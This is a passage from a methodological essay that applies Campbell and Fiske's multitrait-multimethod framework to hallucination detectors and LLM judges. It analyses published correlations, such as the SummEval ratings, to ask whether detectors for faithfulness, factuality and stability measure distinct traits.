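Manakul and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs covers six of the nine cells, but a detector can fill a cell badly, as the word-frequency version did with its single Wikipedia paragraph.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), which proposes a way to train models, expresses the same idea in notation. It uses a function J that compares two answers. If Y\* is the correct answer and Y₁ and Y₂ are two answers sampled from the model, then

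J(Y₁, Y\*) = the correctness of Y₁

J(Y₁, Y₂) = the agreement between Y₁ and Y₂

J can be an exact match, a measure of word overlap or a judge model. Replacing Y\* with Y₂ while keeping J changes the trait, and replacing J while keeping the two answers changes the method.

The same verdict can be wrong under one design and right under the other. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the self-consistency detector flagged a correct height because the model's other answers differed. That flag was a false alarm about factuality under the family design, but a correct detection of an unstable answer under the evidence design.

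The evidence design has its own weakness, because detectors that consult the same evidence can share its faults. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, describe a model that correctly answered "Taylor Momsen" when asked who played Cindy Lou Who in the film about the Grinch. The search found no passage about Momsen, and the judge flagged the answer as a hallucination. When a different search found a relevant passage, the judge accepted the answer. If an NLI model and a similarity measure had received the same useless passages, they might well have flagged the answer too. Their agreement would have appeared in the matrix as agreement about factuality, when it was actually about what the passages supported.

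The source documents also need to contain some errors, or faithfulness and factuality will be hard to separate. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible mistakes into half of the retrieved passages. They tested how well different scores identified a small Llama model's wrong answers, using a measure on which 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random. AlignScore, a small model that rates how well a passage supports a claim, scored 0.21 with the original passages and −0.03 with the altered ones. It still measured support from the passages, but that support no longer indicated whether an answer was true. The probability that the Llama model gave its answer without reading the passages improved from 0.25 to 0.41 on the same measure.

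Su and colleagues also provide some evidence that the choice of evidence matters. They ran 17 detectors on the same answers from two models. Thirteen relied on the model itself, through its samples, its word probabilities or its internal activations, and four checked the answer against retrieved Wikipedia passages. For an average pair of detectors, the share of answers on which one verdict was right and the other wrong was:

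- 31.5% if both relied on the model
- 37.9% if both used retrieved passages
- 42.8% if one relied on the model and the other used retrieved passages.

We would expect this if the kind of evidence affected the verdict, but the differences are modest. Disagreement rates also depend on the detectors' accuracy and thresholds. Of the six possible pairs of detectors that used retrieved passages, four combined a judge model with a BERT classifier, so the 37.9% partly reflects a change of engine. We would need the figures for individual pairs to separate the two effects. Even then, the study covers only about four of the nine cells, because it has no detectors that check faithfulness to a source document.

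### Whether stability behaves like a trait

Stability should count as a trait only if different ways of measuring it agree. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) suggests a similar rule in a multitrait-multimethod framework for evaluating language models in general. It treats sensitivity to the prompt as method variance, but also lists "Instability and Sensitivity" as one of its three traits. It reconciles these by comparing how a model responds to several kinds of change. If translating the question changes the model's answers but paraphrasing it doesn't, the instability is due to the translation procedure. If every kind of change shifts the answers, the instability is a trait of the model.

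Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested whether four detection scores followed stability or correctness more closely. They used 16 models and three multiple-choice benchmarks: TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), Wiki-FACTOR (based on Wikipedia) and Med-HALT (medicine). They measured stability by changing the prompt instead of resampling the answer. Depending on the benchmark, they reordered the worked examples or the answer options, or paraphrased the text, producing 10 to 50 versions of each question. A question counted as stable if two randomly chosen versions had at least a 0.8 probability of producing the same choice.

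The four scores came from the original version of each question:

- Perplexity is the same measure as before, applied to the model's chosen option.
- Entropy is higher when the model's preference is spread more evenly over the options.
- Surprisal compares the model's internal representation of the question with its representation of the question and answer together.
- SelfCheck asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes".

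Although SelfCheck takes its name from SelfCheckGPT, none of the four scores compares several answers, so none is a self-consistency detector as defined here.

Ganesh and colleagues averaged each score over each model's correct answers and over its incorrect ones. They compared the resulting 16 pairs of averages, one per model, with a Wilcoxon test. The test gives a low p-value if the differences mostly go in one direction, and larger differences count more. They then did the same for stable and unstable questions.

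| Benchmark | Comparison | Perplexity | Entropy | Surprisal | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Correct and incorrect | 0.899 | 0.063 | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| TruthfulQA | Stable and unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.025 | <0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Correct and incorrect | 0.039 | <0.001 | 0.231 | 0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Stable and unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Med-HALT | Correct and incorrect | <0.001 | 0.404 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
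| Med-HALT | Stable and unstable | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |

The p-value is below 0.05 in 11 of the 12 stability tests but only 6 of the 12 correctness tests. SelfCheck on Wiki-FACTOR is the clearest exception, since it distinguished correct from incorrect answers (p = 0.001) but not quite stable from unstable ones (p = 0.058). Surprisal on Med-HALT also has a slightly lower p-value for correctness. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the techniques detect consistency and not correctness. The claim that they don't detect correctness is too strong, since half of the correctness tests were significant. A safer conclusion is that the scores followed stability more regularly than correctness.

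Even that conclusion has limits, because p-values don't measure effect size. If a score averaged 0.501 on unstable questions and 0.500 on stable ones in all 16 models, the p-value would be about 0.00003, although the score would be nearly useless for sorting individual questions. A much larger difference could be non-significant if it were reversed in several models. Averaging also hides how far the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap, and Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could have more predictive power than their test shows.

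The individual p-values may not be very dependable either. Ganesh and colleagues repeated the tests with a stability threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8, and all 12 stability tests were then significant. The correctness results should have stayed the same, because the threshold doesn't affect which answers count as correct. But SelfCheck's p-value for correctness on Wiki-FACTOR changed from 0.001 to 0.176, so something else must have differed between the two analyses.

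Some of the scores are also linked to stability by construction. The model chooses the option with the lowest perplexity. High entropy means that the options are nearly tied, so a small change to the prompt can easily change the choice. Entropy would therefore predict stability even if neither had anything to do with knowledge. Ganesh and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice questions and fairly basic scores, so the results may not extend to longer answers or newer detectors.

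Two models' results on Med-HALT give simpler evidence that stability and correctness are different properties. Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, but reordering the options changed Llama-2's choice on 61% of the questions and Llama-3's on only 31%.

### Instability as a sign of error

Defenders of self-consistency detectors can accept all this but argue that instability is a legitimate indirect measure of factual error, since most measurements, including a thermometer's, are indirect. *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (2024) notes that self-consistency methods rely on a link between guessing and disagreement. Campbell and Fiske allow for this kind of argument. In one of their examples, a measure of giving opinions in a projective test best predicted how often people showed disagreement in real discussions. They wrote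 that such correlations might count as evidence of validity if a proper theory explained them.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of calibration in base models, which are trained to predict text but not instruction-tuned. It clusters sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and treats the largest cluster's share as the model's confidence. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could predict text better by giving its most common answers a little less probability. Training rewards better prediction, so it should remove this kind of overconfidence as long as the correction is easy to learn. For the correction to be easy to learn, the model must have a good idea of what its answer will be before it starts writing.

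The theory predicts that confidence will match accuracy in base models that answer directly, but not necessarily in models with instruction training or models that reason step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on four datasets with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. But calibration doesn't guarantee a useful detector. A model that had 70% confidence on every question and got 70% right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help us find the errors.

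In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between base and instruction-tuned models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but 0.51, barely better than chance, on instruction-tuned ones. When they resampled the instruction-tuned models' high-confidence errors, 68.4% came back with the identical false answer. The paper describes this resampling only for confident errors, so the 0.51 may not apply to all the models' answers.

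Other results for semantic entropy are much better, and the mix of errors probably explains much of the difference. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. The low figures largely follow from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for the lack of disagreement among samples. Their results on a set of science questions are more informative, because larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

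If the correct answers stay the same, a detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on each type of error, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose that a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. If 80% of a model's errors are inconsistent, the overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.81. If only 40% are inconsistent, it is 0.63, so the same detector is a much worse measure of factuality.

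Whether an error is stable depends partly on its cause. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty often reveals errors that come from missing knowledge, weak reasoning, too much randomness or failure to follow the source. A model that has learned something false will usually repeat it confidently. This fits Ganesh and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, where most errors were stable and none of the four scores significantly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

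A better engine can't fully solve this problem, because the missing information isn't in the samples. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) trained neural networks to estimate the best performance that any self-consistency method could achieve. Adding answers from a second model raised this ceiling, even when the second model was weaker than the first. The second model may help because it often doesn't repeat the first model's consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The evidence design would therefore need a separate row for another model's answers.

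Instability is a reasonable indirect measure of factual error when a base model gives short, direct answers and most of its errors are guesses. It can also work for an instruction-tuned model if someone has checked that most of its errors on the kind of question it will face are unstable.

The evidence design is better for deciding whether detectors measure the same thing, because it doesn't assume that instability indicates error. It gives stability and factuality separate rows, so we can measure the correlation between them. Suppose this correlation is high for a base model and low for its instruction-tuned version. The evidence design would show that instruction tuning had weakened the connection between stability and factuality. The family design would show only that self-consistency detectors had become worse at measuring factuality, even though they were still computing the same thing.

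## Building the matrix and applying Campbell and Fiske's criteria

After choosing the traits and methods, we measure each trait with every method on the same outputs and correlate each pair of scores. Three traits and three methods give nine scores and 36 correlations. The matrix lists these correlations, usually along with each score's reliability.

### Four kinds of entry

Campbell and Fiske rearranged the results of a 1937 animal study by Anderson into a matrix, which illustrates what the entries mean. Anderson measured hunger, thirst and sex drive in rats with an activity wheel, which records how much a rat runs, and an obstruction box, in which a rat has to cross a barrier to reach a reward. The table gives one example of each kind of entry, with a matching pair of detector scores.

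| What the two scores share | Rats | Correlation | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | Hunger on the wheel, measured twice | 0.83 | The same judge, asked twice whether the source supports an output |
| Trait only | Hunger in the box and on the wheel | 0.48 | A judge and an NLI model, both using the source document |
| Method only | Hunger and thirst, both on the wheel | 0.87 | One judge, using the source document and then retrieved evidence |
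| Neither | Hunger in the box and thirst on the wheel | 0.35 | A judge using the source document and an NLI model using retrieved evidence |

The first row gives the reliability. The second row gives a correlation of the kind Campbell and Fiske call a validity value, because it shows whether different methods agree about a trait.

Hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the wheel measured both, but at 0.35 when the box measured hunger and the wheel measured thirst. The two drives are the same in both comparisons, so most of the difference probably comes from the wheel. Some rats may run more than others regardless of how hungry or thirsty they are. This is method variance, which makes correlations higher within a method than across methods. The comparison assumes that the scores are about equally reliable, since random error also lowers correlations. A later section covers how to correct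 for this.

We need at least two traits and two methods to see this. With only the wheel, we might have concluded from the 0.87 correlation that hungry rats really do tend to be thirsty. If we had measured only hunger, the 0.48 correlation between the box and the wheel would have looked like decent validation, but we wouldn't have known how much of it was specific to hunger.

### Four criteria

Campbell and Fiske's 1959 paper gives four criteria for a valid measure:

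1. Agreement: different methods of measuring a trait should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Across-method comparison: two methods should agree about a trait more than either one's score for that trait agrees with the other's scores for different traits.
3. Within-method comparison: they should also agree about the trait more than either one's score for it agrees with its own scores for different traits.
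4. Pattern: the traits should be related in the same way whatever the method. If hunger and thirst are the most closely related pair on the wheel, they should also be the most closely related pair in the box.

Agreement is evidence of convergent validity, and the other three criteria concern discriminant validity.

Hunger passes the across-method comparison, because its validity value of 0.48 is higher than the four correlations between hunger on one apparatus and a different drive on the other (0.31 to 0.37). It fails the within-method comparison, because hunger and thirst correlate at 0.87 on the wheel. The pattern of correlations also differs between the two methods, since thirst and sex drive are the most closely related pair in the box.

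A measure that fails the within-method comparison can still be useful. Campbell and Fiske thought most measures of individual differences would fail it, and failure can mean only that the method affects the scores more than the trait does. Failing the across-method comparison is more serious. Campbell and Fiske considered this requirement almost too obvious to state, but found that published measures often failed it, sometimes despite substantial validity values.

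### Why the methods should differ as much as possible

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between the most similar methods possible, and validity is agreement between the most different ones. Asking one judge the same question twice is near the reliability end. Comparing two judges built on related models is somewhat closer to the validity end, and comparing a judge with an NLI model is closer still.

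Similar methods can agree because they share an error, like the two thermometers in direct sun. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* describes ideal methods as "differently flawed", such as an employee's, a colleague's and a supervisor's reports of how well the employee resolves conflicts. The employee might exaggerate, while the supervisor might hear only about the conflicts that went badly.

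If two methods share a flaw, it can raise all the correlations between them, including those between different traits. A high validity value is therefore weak evidence on its own. Campbell and Fiske recommend checking how far it exceeds the correlations between different traits measured by the same two methods. These comparison correlations can also be hard to interpret. In one of their examples, people answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. Scores that shared neither subject nor format still correlated at 0.45 and 0.49. This could reflect general experience in workshops, which the tests were partly meant to measure, or an unrelated skill at taking multiple-choice tests.

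Related judge models are likely to share flaws. *Ask Which, Not How Good (2026)* had five open-weight judges score the same material. After adjusting for differences in how the judges used the scale, it found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Two judges from one family therefore shouldn't count as two fully independent methods. The same concern applies to SelfCheckGPT-NLI and HallDetect, which use closely related NLI models.

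Using several formats doesn't fully solve the problem if one model produces all the answers. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had language models act as particular people and measured six personality traits with a questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios and open-ended questions. Scores for the same trait in different formats agreed more than scores for different traits in 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the dataset. That is evidence against a response style that moves all six trait scores together. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria can't show how much of the agreement comes from the persona and how much from the model's own style.

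### A matrix of summary ratings

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, built a matrix that includes a quality close to faithfulness. They used SummEval, a dataset in which 17 summarisation models each summarised 100 news articles. Three experts rated each of the 1,700 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- coherence, or how well the sentences fit together
- consistency, or whether the article supports the facts in the summary
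- fluency, or how well written the individual sentences are
- relevance, or whether the summary selects the important content.

Consistency is the one close to faithfulness. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with self-consistency detectors.

The three methods were the experts' ratings, the G-Eval judge using GPT-3.5 (G-Eval-3.5), and the same judge using GPT-4 (G-Eval-4). Four qualities and three methods give 12 scores and 66 correlations between pairs of scores. All 12 scores had reliabilities between 0.90 and 0.98, measured by how consistently they separated the summarisers across the 100 articles.

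We measure correlation with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. For each pair of summarisers, we check whether both methods put the same one ahead. Tau is the share of pairs on which the methods agree minus the share on which they disagree. Seventeen summarisers make 136 pairs, so if two methods agree on 117 and disagree on 19, tau is (117 − 19)/136, or 0.72.

The next table shows the part of the matrix that compares the experts with G-Eval-4.

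| Experts' rating | G-Eval-4: coherence | G-Eval-4: consistency | G-Eval-4: fluency | G-Eval-4: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Relevance | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The validity values run diagonally from 0.65 at the top left to 0.76 at the bottom right. To pass the across-method comparison, a validity value must be the highest in both its row and its column. Consistency and relevance pass, but coherence and fluency don't. G-Eval-4's coherence score correlates more strongly with the experts' ratings of fluency and relevance (both 0.75) than with their ratings of coherence (0.65).

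The averages for the whole matrix, calculated from the published correlations, show the same difficulty in separating the qualities.

| Pairs of scores | Number | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different methods | 12 | 0.62 |
| Different qualities, different methods | 36 | 0.59 |
| Different qualities, both rated by the experts | 6 | 0.52 |
| Different qualities, both rated by G-Eval-3.5 | 6 | 0.73 |
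| Different qualities, both rated by G-Eval-4 | 6 | 0.71 |

Two methods agree only slightly more when they rate the same quality (0.62) than when they rate different ones (0.59). *Unveiling the Dark*, a study of personality questionnaires, computes the heterotrait-monotrait ratio by dividing the average correlation between different traits across methods by the average correlation for the same trait across methods. For Xiao and colleagues' matrix, the ratio is 0.94. A ratio of 1 would mean that, on average, the methods agreed as much when rating different qualities as when rating the same one. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) treats two traits as poorly separated when the ratio is above 0.85. That threshold was set for a different type of correlation, so it is only a rough guide here.

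Both judges show signs of method variance. Their ratings of different qualities correlate at 0.73 and 0.71, well above the average of 0.59 when the two ratings come from different methods. For example, G-Eval-3.5's scores for coherence and fluency correlate at 0.87, but the correlation falls to between 0.49 and 0.66 if we replace either score with the experts' or G-Eval-4's score for the same quality.

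The experts' ratings show the reverse, with different qualities correlating less within the method (0.52) than across methods (0.59). This could happen if the judges' scores mostly reflected a general impression of the summary, because two fairly distinct expert ratings could each correlate more with that impression than with each other.

The two judges don't seem to share a strong bias, even though both are GPT models. A shared bias should raise the correlations between the two judges' scores, even for different qualities. But the average correlation between different qualities is 0.56 across the two judges, which is lower than the 0.57 between the experts and G-Eval-3.5 and the 0.63 between the experts and G-Eval-4.

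### Does consistency pass?

Consistency has three validity values, one for each pair of methods. The table compares each with the correlations it needs to exceed.

| Pair of methods | Validity value | Consistency with other qualities, across the two methods | Consistency with other qualities, within each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and G-Eval-4 | 0.72 | 0.46, 0.47, 0.50, 0.62, 0.63, 0.65 | Experts: 0.32, 0.46, 0.57. G-Eval-4: 0.54, 0.69, 0.71 |
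| Experts and G-Eval-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.32, 0.46, 0.54, 0.59, 0.59, 0.66 | Experts: 0.32, 0.46, 0.57. G-Eval-3.5: 0.59, 0.60, 0.71 |
| G-Eval-3.5 and G-Eval-4 | 0.51 | 0.35, 0.47, 0.54, 0.54, 0.56, 0.57 | G-Eval-3.5: 0.59, 0.60, 0.71. G-Eval-4: 0.54, 0.69, 0.71 |

All three values pass the agreement criterion. If two rankings of 17 summarisers were unrelated, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so even the lowest, 0.51, is unlikely to be due to chance.

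The value for the experts and G-Eval-4 narrowly passes both comparisons, exceeding the highest correlation across the two methods by 0.07 and the highest within either method by 0.01. Swapping the order of one pair of summarisers changes tau by about 0.015, enough to account for the difference between 0.72 and 0.71.

The other two validity values fail both comparisons. G-Eval-3.5's consistency score follows the experts' ratings of fluency (0.66) more closely than their ratings of consistency (0.56), so a developer who used it to choose the most faithful summariser might partly be selecting for fluency. Between the two judges, the validity value is 0.51, and four of the six correlations across methods and all six within methods are higher.

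When two methods disagree about a trait, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering whether both are inadequate, whether only one is, or whether the supposed trait isn't a single property. Here the experts and G-Eval-4 agree fairly well, while G-Eval-3.5 agrees poorly with both. The simplest explanation is that G-Eval-3.5 is a poor measure of consistency. With only the two G-Eval judges, we couldn't have told which one was inadequate.

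Only two of the 12 validity values in the matrix pass the across-method comparison against all six correlations. These are the correlations between the experts and G-Eval-4 on consistency and on relevance. Consistency also passes the within-method comparison, but relevance fails it because G-Eval-4's relevance and coherence scores correlate at 0.90.

The correlations between qualities don't follow much of a common pattern either. Coherence correlates most strongly with relevance in the ratings from the experts and G-Eval-4, but with fluency in those from G-Eval-3.5. Campbell and Fiske measured how similar two such patterns were by correlating one set of correlations with the other. For trainee psychologists' ratings of themselves and of their teammates, the result was 0.84 across 231 pairs of traits. The same calculation for Xiao and colleagues' matrix gives 0.40 for the experts and G-Eval-3.5,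 0.36 for the experts and G-Eval-4, and 0.52 for the two G-Eval judges. These figures are very uncertain because four qualities give only six pairs.

A measure can also be useful without having the highest validity value. Xiao and colleagues tested SummaQA, an older metric that checks whether a program can answer questions about the article by reading the summary. Its scores agreed with the experts' ratings of consistency slightly less than G-Eval-4's did, but they were unrelated to the other three qualities, so Xiao and colleagues consider it the more desirable measure of consistency. When we test whether a change to a summariser has improved its faithfulness, a higher score on such a metric is less likely to reflect better writing instead of better support.

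### What this matrix can't establish

Seventeen summarisers are too few to interpret small differences between correlations. The summarisers could also differ in general ability, with the better ones doing better on all four qualities. This would raise all the correlations, because the matrix uses each summariser's average scores. A detector has to sort individual outputs, and the correlations between qualities may be quite different across individual outputs than across averages.

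The thresholds in Xiao and colleagues' statistical model imply that 86% to 89% of the experts' consistency ratings were 5s, the top rating, a much larger share than for coherence or relevance. Campbell and Fiske warn that a matrix is harder to interpret when the range of scores is narrower for some traits than for others, because a narrow range lowers correlations.

The bigger limitation for our question is that the matrix has no self-consistency or entailment detector and no measure of factuality. Without those detectors, it can't show whether the three families agree. Campbell and Fiske point out that a matrix can distinguish a trait only from the other traits in it. Even a clear pass would therefore have shown that consistency differs from coherence, fluency and relevance, but not that it differs from factuality.

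GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old models. The evidence on newer judges is mixed, partly because the qualities they rate can be related in the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues had four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, and they conclude that the judges couldn't properly distinguish the criteria. That may be right, but correct answers may also tend to be complete. Without a second method of measuring the same criteria, we can't tell how much of the overlap comes from the judges.

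In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLM judges from four companies scored Brazilian student essays on five competencies. The average correlation between a judge's scores for different competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges, compared with 0.64 for human scores. Good writers tend to do well on several competencies, so these correlations don't prove a halo effect, in which one impression of an essay affects all of a judge's scores.

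Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the part of the scores explained by the essay's overall quality, and looked at the correlations that remained. On two sets of English essays, no judge had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two trained human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, because the results changed considerably with the essays and the statistical model. Among six cheaper judges, asking about each competency separately reduced the median halo effect from 0.31 to 0.16.

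Xiao and colleagues' matrix is less open to this objection than Feuer and colleagues' results, because the experts and the judges rated the same summaries. If the qualities were closely related in those summaries, the experts' ratings of them should have been strongly correlated too. Averaging the three experts' ratings doesn't explain their lower correlations, because each expert's own ratings of different qualities correlate at an average of only 0.42 to 0.52. Asking about each quality separately may not solve the problem, since G-Eval normally uses a separate prompt for each quality.

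*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao et al., 2024) found similar confusion when GPT-3.5 rated SummEval summaries with different prompts. GPT-3.5's explanations for a score on one quality sometimes discussed another. Hu and colleagues then tested this more directly by editing texts to damage one quality and checking whether the scores for unrelated qualities also fell. One edit added an unsupported claim that a character had "extensive experience in tech gadget reviews", which should lower a score for hallucination but not one for grammar. This avoids the problem of qualities that naturally go together, because each edit is meant to change only one. They report that even GPT-4 confused some qualities.

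### Human ratings can blur traits too

Expert ratings aren't a perfect standard. Xiao and colleagues built a second matrix that treated each of the three experts as a separate method. Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, only slightly higher than the 0.65 to 0.71 between the same expert's ratings of coherence and relevance.

Xiao and colleagues then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a stated set of unobserved factors can reproduce the observed correlations. Their model had four factors, one for each quality, and each expert's rating depended only on the factor for the quality being rated. The model fitted the data well, but the factors for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86.

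| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.51 | | |
| Fluency | 0.56 | 0.68 | |
| Relevance | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.86 means that the two factors share about 74% of their variance (0.86 squared). The model's good fit is consistent with this overlap, because the model doesn't restrict how strongly the factors correlate. Xiao and colleagues suggest checking whether the definitions are distinct enough, the instructions to the experts are clear, and the summaries include enough cases in which the two qualities differ.

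The correlation of 0.86 may be high because summaries that select the right content really are more coherent, or because each expert let one impression influence both ratings. The model has no factor for an individual expert's habits, so any such influence could raise the correlation between the two qualities. Separating these explanations requires a model with factors for methods as well as traits.

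The experts distinguished consistency from the other qualities much better. Their consistency ratings correlated between experts at 0.68 to 0.79, while no expert's consistency ratings correlated above 0.67 with any expert's ratings of another quality. Consistency therefore passes both comparisons for every pair of experts, though only narrowly in the closest case. This makes it less likely that G-Eval-3.5 failed on consistency because the experts confused it with something else.

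## What published disagreements among detectors show

Detectors can disagree because they measure the same property with a lot of error, or because they measure different properties. Studies that compare detectors seldom test these explanations directly, but some of their numbers can be used to test them.

Suppose two detectors both measure factuality and each catches 70% of false answers. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 42% of false answers (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Detectors can therefore disagree often even when they measure the same trait. But if unrelated errors fully explain the disagreement, one detector's verdict should not help us predict the other's once we know whether the answer is true.

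If the detectors measure different traits, they should disagree mostly on outputs that have one trait but not another, such as true statements that the source doesn't mention or false answers that a model repeats every time. Which detector looks best should also depend on which trait the labels reflect.

### Weak correlations among faithfulness metrics

Kulkarni and colleagues compared several metrics on replies that already had labels. Three sets came from Begin, a collection of dialogues in which each reply should rest on a given piece of knowledge and people had labelled the replies. Two came from HaluEval, which mixes correct answers with hallucinated ones written by ChatGPT. The metrics were:

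- Critic, an NLI-based classifier trained on dialogues
- a judge labelled GPT-4, which was actually the smaller GPT-4o-mini
- Consistency, a model trained to rate factual consistency (it doesn't sample several answers, so it isn't a self-consistency detector)
- K-BertScore, which measures how similar the reply is in meaning to the supplied knowledge
- Q² NLI, which writes questions about the reply, answers them from the knowledge, and uses an NLI model to compare the answers
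- an ensemble of these five.

The next table shows each metric's average agreement with the labels across all five sets and the share of Begin replies it flagged as hallucinated.

| Metric | Average agreement | Flagged, CMU-DoG | Flagged, TopicalChat | Flagged, Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.67 | 96% | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-4 judge | 0.74 | 73% | 52% | 48% |
| Consistency | 0.50 | All but 1 reply | All but 1 reply | All but 12 replies |
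| K-BertScore | 0.65 | All but 3 replies | All but 1 reply | All but 1 reply |
| Q² NLI | 0.68 | 36% | 54% | 67% |
| Ensemble | 0.72 | All but 1 reply | All but 1 reply | 61% |

The figures for Critic and the judge are weighted F1 scores, which grade yes-or-no verdicts, while the others, including the ensemble's 0.72, are areas under a precision-recall curve, which grade continuous scores. On weighted F1, the ensemble averages 0.73, close to the judge's 0.74, but the averages hide large differences. The ensemble beat the judge by 0.87 to 0.66 on HaluEval's questions and lost by 0.45 to 0.74 on its dialogues. The ensemble combines its five metrics based on what their scores have in common, without using the labels, and on the HaluEval dialogues the scores apparently had something other than hallucination in common.

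Kulkarni and colleagues call the apparent success of Consistency and K-BertScore on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat a mirage. Both metrics flagged nearly every reply as hallucinated, and about 83% of the CMU-DoG replies and 82% of the TopicalChat replies were. The metrics therefore gave the same correct verdict on over 80% of the replies, but two programs that flagged every reply would have agreed just as often.

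Kulkarni and colleagues found that rank correlations between metrics were mostly weak or absent. K-BertScore and Q² NLI had a mild positive correlation on every dataset, while Consistency and the judge had a moderate negative one on Begin. The metrics agreed significantly only on Wizard of Wikipedia.

Some of this weakness comes from the metrics flagging replies at different rates. On CMU-DoG, Critic flagged 96% of replies and the judge 73%. Even if Critic had flagged every reply that the judge flagged, the correlation between their verdicts could not have exceeded 0.32. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where both flagged about half, the limit was 0.88. The low correlation on CMU-DoG is therefore poor evidence that Critic and the judge measure different things.

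The Begin results supply correlations for a multitrait-multimethod matrix between methods that are all meant to measure faithfulness. The judge's prompt for Begin defines a reply as hallucinated if it goes beyond the supplied knowledge, even if the addition is true. Kulkarni and colleagues also studied factuality, but they used a different set of replies, to questions from TruthfulQA, so we can't correlate those factuality scores with the faithfulness scores from Begin.

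### Equal accuracy, different claims

Several of these metrics were poor, and poor metrics will correlate weakly whatever they are meant to measure. Godbole and Jia provide a better test because their two best detectors were almost equally accurate. Across 14 datasets of claims paired with documents, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims against documents, averaged 77.4% balanced accuracy, and GPT-4-turbo as a judge averaged 76.2%.

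Godbole and Jia calculated what share of the claims flagged as unsupported by at least one of the two detectors was flagged by both. This overlap was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine. Overlap can be this low even when the detectors agree on most of their flags. If each detector flags 100 claims and 67 of them are the same, the overlap is 67/133, or about 50%.

Unrelated errors would produce even less overlap. Suppose that a quarter of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that each detector correctly classifies 77% of the supported claims and 77% of the unsupported ones. Each would flag 365 claims. If their errors were independent, they would both flag about 188, an overlap of 35%. The overlap would be lower if unsupported claims were rarer, as they were in nine of the datasets. But at least four of those nine had an overlap of 50% or more, since only five datasets fell below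 that. This is a rough calculation, because accuracy varied between datasets, but it suggests that the two detectors make some of the same mistakes.

Detectors may agree partly because they share a sensitivity to wording. All five detectors in the study tended to miss unsupported claims that reused many of the document's word pairs, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers. They also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the document heavily. Agreement between two such detectors would partly reflect how closely a claim copies the document's wording, as well as whether the document supports it.

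Some of the disagreement may also come from thresholds, as with the dialogue summaries described earlier. On the ExpertQA dataset, the two best detectors had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did nearly the reverse.

Earlier, TRUE (2022) and AggreFact (2023) also tested many detectors against human labels of whether a text was consistent with its source. Godbole and Jia's datasets include parts of AggreFact. All of this work fills in only the faithfulness row of the matrix. Even in that row, Godbole and Jia's five detectors are less varied than they look, because three belong to the MiniCheck series and the other two are GPT models.

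### A benchmark built from disagreements

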